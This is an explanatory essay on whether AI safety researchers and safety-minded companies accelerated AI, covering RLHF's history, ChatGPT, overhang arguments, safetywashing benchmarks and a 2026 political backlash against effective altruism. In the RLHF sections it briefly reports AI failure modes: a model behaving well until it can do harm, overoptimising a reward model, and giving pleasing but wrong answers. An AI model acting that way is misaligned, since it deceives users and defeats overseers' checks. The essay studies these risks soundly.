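*What just happened?* argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did a great deal to make AI more capable, and that the distinction between safety and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. Its author isn't certain that faster progress has been bad for the world, but argues that people who regularly achieve the opposite of what they set out to do shouldn't be trusted with so much power over the outcome.

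The essay also identifies a problem with displacement. An employee who makes AI more capable can say that a competitor would soon have done the same work. But many people at the competitors were also worried about safety and gave the same excuse. If researchers at three companies each discount their own contribution because the other two would have made it, nobody counts the harm. In the invented cohort, subtracting the 2 capabilities workers who displaced somebody was reasonable for one small programme. It would be a mistake if every programme did it while sending people to the same few companies.

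Safety researchers who join an AI company may also stay silent about its faults. The essay's main example is Paul Christiano, whose ideas shaped much of modern alignment research. The author found no public criticism of OpenAI from his time there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Outsiders could take his presence as a sign that the company's strategy was sound. The essay acknowledges that it's normal not to criticise an employer, but expects more from the leaders of a movement that wants to influence the world. The author also admits to having once voted down a critical post, probably for fear that it would alienate OpenAI. So people who want good relations with a company can feel pressure to stay quiet even if they don't work there.

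Supporters can reply that private objections sometimes achieve more than public ones, and that people who resign can speak with knowledge that outsiders lack. lukeprog counts the companies' own safety policies among the field's concrete achievements. But private influence is very hard to check, because an employee who only felt influential might describe their job in the same words as one who prevented a reckless release.

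The dispute matters a great deal to the sum for the invented cohort. Suppose 6 of the 15 added safety researchers work at frontier companies, and their work also speeds up AI. Let *s* be the harm each does this way, measured like h. The net effect becomes

15 − 6s − 2h.

If h is 1, the programme does harm once s is above about 2.2, even if all 15 safety researchers are sincere. A survey would still count all of them as successes. A funder who wants to know whether the programme helps or harms would therefore learn more by asking what alumni at these companies work on than by counting them. Work on security against theft and tests for dangerous abilities probably speeds up AI less than work on better general training methods, though any of these jobs can come with pressure to keep quiet.

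### People, mentors or something else?

BlueDot's Erwan thinks talent is the field's bottleneck. MATS's interviews suggest that the field specifically lacks senior people to supervise the many able junior researchers who want to enter, even where there is money to pay everyone. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker considers the field extremely short of grantmakers.

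Each of them names a shortage that their own organisation is recruiting for or trying to fix. MATS's finding deserves somewhat more weight because it is awkward for a programme that trains hundreds of junior researchers. The finding is also compatible with Erwan's view, since a field of a few thousand people can be short of workers in general and especially short of supervisors.

If mentors are the limit, displacement is high, because each new junior researcher takes a place that another could have filled. In the last row of the table, for example, a cohort of 100 adds only 3. The 2025 MATS alumni survey gives some reason for concern. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only decide which of two good candidates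 gets the job. A reference is more useful than a stronger CV, because an organisation with no time to supervise may not hire anyone until it finds a person it can trust.

Some shortages have little to do with research talent. A few large organisations told MATS that they had room for more people but couldn't get permission to hire them. In policy work, technically strong candidates often don't know how a legislature or an agency operates, and the interviewees thought candidates could learn this only by working in one. This supports offering placements like Horizon's rather than another course.

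AI is also changing which people the field needs. Senior engineers get more out of AI agents than junior engineers, who often accept bad code that somebody later has to rewrite. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions and direct AI systems. AI has improved quickly since those interviews, so the change may come towards the early end of that range. But research judgement usually takes years to develop, and people have mostly gained it by doing the junior work that is disappearing.

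## Did safety-minded companies and research speed up AI?

Most alumni of today's training programmes join an industry that an earlier generation of people worried about AI helped to create. That generation founded or funded three of the leading companies, and some of them developed the training method that turned language models into popular chatbots. They had safety reasons each time, but critics argue that the main effect was to speed up AI development.

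### The safety case for building AI companies

Shane Legg had given talks about the dangers of human-level AI before he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that once developers get close to superintelligence, it might be best to pause and have the world's greatest mathematicians study the systems. Only a developer with a comfortable lead could pause without being overtaken, so there was a safety case for gathering the best researchers in one careful company.

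DeepMind gave up some of its independence when Google bought it in 2014, and OpenAI's arrival made a comfortable lead less likely. The founders' worries also didn't automatically become company policy. In a comment on *What just happened?*, someone who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy group from 2018 recalls that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. The commenter says it took months of internal pressure to change this, but that things steadily improved afterwards.

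OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders promised to develop AI for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to spread it as widely as was safe, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers had pledged $1 billion.

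In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that OpenAI mostly worked on advancing AI. It expected the grant's main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the money paid for. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and for studying future policy problems.

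Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It thought a funder involved in OpenAI could help steer it, meet leading researchers and make safety work more respectable among them. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure that OpenAI's strategy was right. It had disagreed with the founders' early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important.

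Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were also very close. The funder had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most important companies largely on the advice of its technical advisers. Two of its advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, but it is fair to question how independent the advice was.

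In an early criticism, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman argued that besides money, Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI a leading safety funder's endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy had already addressed the grant's size, saying that it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, and that its grants to smaller groups were limited because it avoided supplying too much of any one organisation's budget.

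The grant didn't create OpenAI, and it equaled only 3% of what other backers had pledged, though pledges aren't always paid in full. Without it, OpenAI might have raised money elsewhere or turned to commercial investors before 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The endorsement may have mattered more than the money, but its effect is harder to measure. Outsiders also can't tell what Karnofsky achieved on the board, because its discussions are confidential.

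Later events suggest that a board seat gives less control over a successful company than it seems to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its chief executive. Most of the staff sided with him, and he was back within days. The next year OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had set up to work on controlling AI more capable than people.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founders wrote that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that they weren't confident it would go well. They wanted to study safety on capable models instead of in theory or on toy problems. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on that statement, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it didn't discuss incentives. He wrote that founders,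 investors and employees would all gain from going faster, and that Anthropic hadn't explained why they would resist or how its work would affect other companies. Even a careful new competitor can make things worse, as in the model where subsidising the more careful of two developers leads the other to cut corners.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has said in an interview that the company had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and kept it private for fear of speeding up the race. But OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic's restraint gained little time and may have reduced its influence. Some people who worry about AI now wish that Claude had come first, because the public would have taken Anthropic's warnings more seriously. Anthropic itself later began to advance the frontier, and by August 2026 none of its employees had publicly resigned over the change, according to *What just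 happened?*.

### How people's judgements train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's choices between outputs. This is useful because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. For example, most people can pick the better of two summaries, but nobody can specify in code what makes a summary good.

People first compare pairs of the model's outputs. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each output a score r that predicts which one people will choose:

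chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores two points more than B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is about 88%. The original model is then trained by trial and error with these scores as its reward, so people don't have to judge every attempt. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and too much training for a high score will produce outputs that score better than they should. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from where it started.

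In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, which mattered because most researchers had assumed that such feedback would be too expensive.

Christiano didn't think RLHF would make very advanced AI safe. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) lists two ways it could fail: people may be unable to tell whether an output is good, and a model may behave well until it has a chance to do harm. Christiano hoped to fix these problems with more elaborate methods. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who may then spot errors that the judge alone would miss and a single system wouldn't point out. Like RLHF, these methods learn from expensive human judgements, so he wanted to get RLHF, the simpler method, working first.

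### From backflips to ChatGPT

The researchers soon wanted to try RLHF on language, which required better language models than anyone had. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it. This was part of his case for scaling up OpenAI's GPT models. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips, when few researchers outside the company were considering anything close to that scale.

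This account comes from Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in 2021 and published *What just happened?* in 2026. He draws on his memory, conversations with former colleagues and two books about the industry. According to Ngo, Christiano opposed scaling up GPT-2, while Geoffrey Irving, who led much of the work on RLHF for language, supported the strategy.

OpenAI presented the first major result in early 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, first on written demonstrations and then through RLHF. Human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At about two operations per parameter, the smaller model needed about 2.6 billion operations per token and the larger one 350 billion. A company could therefore offer a model people liked better while using less than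 1% of the computation.

The result shows that a model's usefulness depends on more than its size. People preferred the small model's answers, but this doesn't show that it knew more or could solve harder problems. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Ngo writes that the larger model had also learned from demonstrations, but the GPT-3 in this comparison was trained with neither demonstrations nor RLHF, so some of the improvement could have come from the demonstrations. Beth Barnes, a safety researcher, says InstructGPT may also have learned the particular tastes of the people who rated it. Ngo later accepted that this could greatly reduce the hundredfold advantage.

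Another project, WebGPT, let a model look things up online. John Schulman, who led it, argued that this would make models more honest, and several safety researchers joined him for that reason. A colleague on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that it was a poor one. WebGPT became ChatGPT's direct predecessor, and one researcher described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

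OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a Reuters report quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and analysts at the bank UBS called this the fastest growth of any consumer application. Google and Microsoft began racing each other.

DeepMind had developed a chatbot in a similar way. Irving moved there from OpenAI in 2019 and argued that a model could learn a great deal from text alone, which Hassabis doubted. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis later said that he hadn't expected the method to work, but that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." So safety researchers played a large part in building the three leading chatbots of 2022: ChatGPT, Sparrow and the early Claude.

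### Christiano and Habryka on the cost of RLHF

Christiano published his defence of RLHF research two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that a field makes progress by solving real problems one at a time. He thought warnings about how RLHF will eventually fail would persuade few people if nobody had built it, and that researchers learn more by studying a working system. He added that an alignment community that avoided commercially useful work would lack the engineering experience to implement its later ideas.

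Christiano thought the harm was small. He argued that companies could have got much of the benefit by training models on good examples, and that they would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He also argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had made AI progress a few tenths of a percent faster from 2017 to 2020. At 0.3%, that comes to about four days over four years.

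Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had just proved valuable in ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. By early 2023, an argument he had heard earlier for why RLHF was harmless looked wrong. Some people had told him that RLHF wouldn't remove an obstacle to selling AI, because if it were valuable, companies that cared only about capability would already be working on it.

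Christiano gave most of the credit to other factors. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and it showed the public how much language models had improved since 2020. People would have learned this eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

The evidence on RLHF itself is mixed. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released two versions of the same product. The first learned by imitating outputs that people had rated highly, and the second used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. One commenter who had talked to both the first version and ChatGPT found ChatGPT much better. The products may also have had different training data, in which case even a fair comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

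Habryka's other example was a Bing chatbot nicknamed Sydney, which gave some bizarre and hostile answers after Microsoft released it in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that such a chatbot wasn't commercially viable. However, another commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, which other models trained without RLHF did not. Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. Still, RLHF does seem to help more with preventing terrible answers than with producing good ones, and a large company releasing a chatbot cares a great deal about preventing them.

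The two men's estimates were closer than their argument had suggested. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT could have had an effect of that size. He guessed that its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the new money went to companies aiming directly at powerful AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

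Christiano also weakened his own case by conceding that debate and similar methods, which he had expected to start working on fairly small models, needed models about 100 times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other problems in the meantime. He thinks the more serious charge against safety researchers is that they helped to train large language models at all.

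### Ngo's history and its critics

Ngo argues that safety-minded companies and research did speed up AI, though he focuses less on how many weeks they sped it up by than on how people reasoned. In his account, researchers at each company argued that they could study safety properly only on more capable models, and then built those models. They told themselves that somebody else would build them anyway, but that person was often another safety researcher with the same excuse.

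He sees the same thing happening now. Anthropic wants AI to automate alignment research, and a model that gets better at alignment research probably also gets better at making AI more capable. He also expects that methods for supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check will produce valuable training data before they make superhuman AI safe.

This is one participant's account, and Ngo admits he joined OpenAI partly for prestige. He infers motives from behaviour, which is risky when the people involved haven't explained themselves. He also withdrew one of his examples, a claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's *scaling laws* paper, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. Commenters had replied that OpenAI delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

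Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising advanced AI, gave the most useful reply. He agreed that the work had made AI more valuable, but thought this was unavoidable. Many of the faults that customers complain about are alignment problems, so learning to fix them also improves the product. He also defended starting with RLHF. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they wouldn't have known whether the arguments helped or whether the human ratings alone would have been enough.

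Marks's main objection was that Ngo had counted the downsides of the work and assumed that its benefits were close to zero. Today's models cause far less havoc than they could. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they can help with safety work whose results are hard to score. Marks thinks that building AI from language models contributed to all three advantages. These advantages could matter a great deal if developers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

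Ngo replied that many things had gone better than expected but that most of this was luck. Neither can easily prove the other wrong. Language models might have written out their reasoning no matter who built them, since they learn from text that people wrote. The work that makes models refuse to do harm seems harder to dismiss as luck, though companies would probably have done some of it anyway to protect their reputations.

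Another commenter, Raymond Arnold, argued that companies have every reason to fix obvious problems when they appear. Safety researchers who fix these problems early, he said, help the companies go faster and have less time for problems whose solutions nobody can sell. The best answer is that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to want it fixed but not obvious enough to make the company, let alone the world, stop until it is fixed, so early work can still make a difference.

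Other critics said that Ngo's alternative would have left AI to people who worried less. Google and Meta would have continued their research, and the heads of the leading companies might never have warned the public about extinction. This point is serious because those warnings helped make the subject respectable, but it is a stronger argument for having a few influential people inside the companies than for having hundreds of safety-minded engineers who make the models more capable.

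### Does using up an overhang buy time?

Some researchers argued that faster progress could make AI safer, and used Bostrom's worry about a hardware overhang to support going faster. They reasoned that if companies use spare computing capacity early, they can't exploit it all at once later, when AI is more dangerous.

As an invented example, suppose that going from nearly dangerous AI to dangerous AI takes ten times as much computing power. If companies are spending only $1 billion on a training run when they reach nearly dangerous AI, they can spend $10 billion on the next one and reach dangerous AI in about a year. If they are already spending $10 billion and can't afford more, they have to wait for computing to get ten times cheaper, which takes between six and seven years if its price halves every two years. Dangerous AI could still arrive earlier in the second case, because the early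 spending made nearly dangerous AI arrive sooner. But researchers would have several more years with nearly dangerous systems, and Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen with such systems.

Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. He wrote that if companies had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly. He thought the world would be significantly safer if training transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. Altman also argued that faster progress would reduce a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo believed him until he heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

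The argument depends on a ceiling that early progress doesn't raise, but spending since then suggests that it did. According to figures cited in *What just happened?*, AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies were investing more than the whole world put into producing oil and gas. ChatGPT used up existing chips, but it also helped persuade investors to pay for many more.

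Defenders can answer that this would have happened whenever the race began, and that a later race would have started with better chips and might have gone faster. This can't be ruled out or tested, and several people who might be expected to defend this "overhang" argument no longer do. Marks calls the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect. Another of Ngo's critics, who once found them extremely convincing, now doubts that progress would have been much faster if the boom had come four years later.

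Ngo adds that some safety advocates used the argument to justify better algorithms, while others used it to justify more investment or more public awareness. Each assumed that something else would keep progress slow. That assumption fails if advocates speed up everything that could have limited progress.

The overhang argument looks weaker still if AI can speed up its own development through better software alone, which Christiano and other prominent researchers take seriously. Companies could then make rapid progress without waiting for new chips. One of Ngo's critics replies that a software-driven speed-up would still be slower if it began with fewer chips available. That is correct, but another commenter notes that it now seems likely to begin while the supply of chips is growing fastest. If so, the people who tried to use up the overhang chose nearly the worst possible time. Ngo himself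 doesn't expect a software-driven speed-up, but he argues that people who expect one soon can't also use the overhang argument to defend their past work.

### When a safety score measures capability

Researchers can also mistake capability for safety when they try to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested whether models that do better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning also do better on safety benchmarks. One of its authors wrote in a comment on *What just happened?* that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with general capability. These included tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which RLHF trains models to do.

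If scores on a safety benchmark go up whenever models get more capable, companies will raise them without help from safety researchers. A donor who pays for higher scores may be paying for an improvement that would have happened anyway, or for capability research labeled as safety research. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how closely each safety benchmark tracks capability, instead of relying on arguments that it is relevant to safety.

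A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes in medicine, for instance, and patients benefit whatever the cause. A high correlation also doesn't show that work on the benchmark made AI more capable, since greater capability could instead have raised the benchmark scores. Many safety scores did not closely follow capability, so more capable models don't solve every safety problem by themselves. The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, and the proportions may be different for today's models.

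A model trained with RLHF may score well because it gives answers people like, even when those answers are wrong in ways people can't see. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a 2023 review, notes that researchers had pointed out many of RLHF's problems years earlier. The review calls for companies to disclose more about how they use RLHF, so that outsiders can check for such failures.

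### How much later would AI have arrived?

Nobody has measured how much safety-minded people sped up AI. The available estimates are personal guesses, and they cover different things:

| Who made the guess | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
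| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's history | Everything the AI safety community did | At most 2 to 4 years |

The small figures and the large one could all be right, because one researcher or product may make little difference even if a whole community makes a lot, especially if its members would most likely have replaced each other. But it would be wrong to add up every contribution as if nobody else could have made it. For example, if two founders could only have started a company together, each would get full credit for it.

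Some of the important steps had nothing to do with safety. Google researchers invented the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI was the first to train one on large amounts of text in the way that led to GPT. Those ideas were public and chips were getting cheaper every year, so somebody would eventually have scaled up language models. OpenAI's own success was less certain. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman recalls a "deeply uncertain start" and success "against all reasonable odds". Without OpenAI, large language models would probably still have been developed, but later and perhaps by Google.

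Even a reliable estimate of how many months this work sped up AI wouldn't settle whether it did harm, because it also matters how safe AI is when it reaches a dangerous level of capability. One of Ngo's commenters suggests comparing how good alignment would be at today's level of capability in different scenarios. If Anthropic's staff had all worked on safety somewhere else, instead of mostly on capabilities, alignment would probably be further along at this level. If nobody worried about AI had ever entered the field, it would probably be worse. The founders of these companies look much better by the second comparison than by the first, but the first is closer to the choice they faced.

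A few people held back, and they provide some of the only direct evidence about restraint. More than a year before the technique became common, a researcher known as Janus knew that language models do better when they write out their reasoning before answering, but didn't publicise it widely. A researcher who had urged the open-source group EleutherAI to keep the same idea quiet now says it isn't clear that this made any difference, and isn't sure about doing it again. In early 2023 Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed similar ways to get more out of language models but didn't publish them. He says the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026, while a group that had pursued those ideas might have become larger and better known. Funders seldom find out when a researcher has decided not to build something.

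## What political reaction has the strategy provoked?

A congressman may support location checks on chips because he wants to stop smuggling. If he later learns that some of the bill's backers hoped to use the same technology to enforce limits on American companies, he may feel used, even if everything they told him about smuggling was true. Opponents can feel misled too, because they spent their time arguing about smuggling when the real disagreement was about a treaty.

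The distrust can spread to work that has nothing to do with the bill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one funder supports ten other projects, each as valuable as the bill. Keeping quiet about the treaty makes the bill 10 percentage points more likely to pass. But there is a 30% chance that a journalist finds out, which would make each of the other projects 5 points less likely to succeed. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 × 5 = 15 points, which outweighs the 10-point gain. If the group lobbying for the bill runs only two of the ten projects, however, its own expected loss is only 3 points, so it has a reason to keep quiet even when its funder would prefer it to be open.

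### Fellows in Congress

The first big controversy came in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute's AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks while Congress was considering how to regulate AI. Critics worried that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms and toward distant catastrophes, which might benefit the AI companies close to Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also describes the placements and Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND.

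Open Philanthropy published its grants, but a lawmaker who takes a fellow's advice may not know who pays the fellow or what the funder hopes to achieve. Reporters established who paid the fellows, but that does not show that the fellows wrote policy for their funder.

### What set off the attacks of September 2026?

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how time and money can do the most good. The movement dates back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Many effective altruists later came to see AI as one of the greatest dangers.

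On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted a warning about AI that had 173 million views by 25 September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Dario Amodei published an essay on the need to pace frontier development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had backed it in July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

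The administration responded within a week. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the administration argued this view of AI safety would make the United States fall behind China. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds that officials feared a slowdown could hurt the stock market.

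The next week a memo began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. He wrote that effective altruism puts "shrimp over families" and named Amodei as one of the people who built its network.

### How much of it was true?

The claims about money and personal ties were largely accurate. Funders linked to effective altruism pay for much of AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic. But neither she nor her brother identifies as an effective altruist. The line about shrimp caricatures a real interest in animal welfare. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development had for many years received much more of the movement's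 money than AI (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, makes the more serious charge that the summer's warnings were a "premeditated effort". He traces the two nonprofits that helped organise the July letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, to effective altruism. For example, one of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, and Encode lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. These ties are real, but the letter acknowledged the two nonprofits' help. Its organisers were responding to the attack on Hugging Face, which they had not arranged, and advocates of every kind prepare for events that might make people listen. Wang's evidence shows that a well-connected network moved quickly, but not that the 1,300 signatories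 were insincere.

AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a similar allegation about Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He says that Coxon worried about AI and belonged to this community before working at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the community helped him time and publicise his exit. If so, reports that Coxon had only recently become alarmed were misleading. But Goertzel accepts that the fear seems heartfelt, and Coxon left two months before his shares vested.

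Distrust also spread to technical organisations. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to what it calls the "censorship industry" of the social media era. Its targets include METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and RAND. It objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government, but neither fact is evidence about the quality of METR's tests.

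The complaint about disclosure is strongest against Humans First, a group that campaigns against big AI companies and appeals to conservatives. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that its founders came from effective altruism and didn't say so when they set it up. They recruited a correspondent from *War Room*, the programme of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, as a co-founder. *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports the accusation that the group was a Trojan horse built by members of the Center for AI Safety.

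The Dossier is a partisan outlet, and its evidence about who founded Humans First falls well short of showing that the group exists to censor AI. The Center is also an odd representative of effective altruism, because its director, Dan Hendrycks, has published an essay accusing utilitarians at AI companies of endangering humanity. Still, a conservative who joined without knowing the founders' background could reasonably feel deceived, even if he agreed with everything the group said.

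### Who spread the attacks?

Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had long been in use, and each became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the White House, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, also took part. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that the hosts spent much of an episode describing the alarm over Coxon's warnings as an orchestrated campaign.

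This is good evidence that people with a financial interest amplified the attacks, but weaker evidence that they planned them together. Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing the story, so the sample can't show what share of all criticism came from industry. People who already agree can also post the same thing in the same week without planning it, and safety advocates can fairly make the same defence. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think companies exaggerate the dangers to promote their products.

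The donors are only partly known. Super PACs have to name theirs, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz to Leading the Future, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Johnston describes another active group, Alliance for the Future, as a *dark-money* group, meaning that it doesn't disclose its funders, so outsiders can't tell whether AI companies pay for its work. They also can't tell whether anybody paid the individual commentators.

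### Did policy, grants or jobs change?

The campaign probably had little effect on federal policy, because the administration already opposed binding rules. In May, officials were worried enough about Anthropic's Mythos model to consider reviewing models before release. Basu reports that Trump weakened a plan for a 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders objected, more than three months before anyone posted about Americanism.

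The measures that followed were milder than the slogans. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

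At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risks, including the risk of losing control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). A month earlier, Michael had called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Officials were therefore willing to adopt some of the movement's ideas while attacking the movement, though none of these steps legally binds companies.

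The main accounts of the campaign don't mention any grant, fellowship or job that ended because of it. Smaller losses, such as a congressional office quietly turning down a fellow, would be hard to see. The Chip Security Act is a partial test of the campaign's effect. Congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the defence bill even though an AI safety group had lobbied for it throughout the autumn. But the act's sponsors had their own reasons for wanting it, and a measure with less support might have fared worse.

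### Who gained from the race with China?

The administration's main argument against AI safety was one that some safety advocates had helped to promote. Transformer traces how companies, investors and officials used the story of a race with China:

| Who told the story | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale |
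| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy | He started a hedge fund that now manages over $1.5 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Tighter controls on chip exports | Biden tightened them, and Trump later loosened some |
| Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests | Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
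| A group that Meta funds | Fewer state AI laws | Trump's 2025 AI plan discouraged state regulation |

The table doesn't show that the story caused each result. Palantir would have won some military contracts anyway, for example.

Technology companies were using the argument about competition with China before safety advocates had much influence in Washington. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

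Some people close to AI safety argued that whoever builds AGI first could dominate the world permanently. This was a strong argument for export controls, and Amodei's 2024 case for them drew on a RAND draft. But if losing the race would be permanent, almost any delay at home looks reckless, including one for safety tests. The campaign against SB 1047 warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

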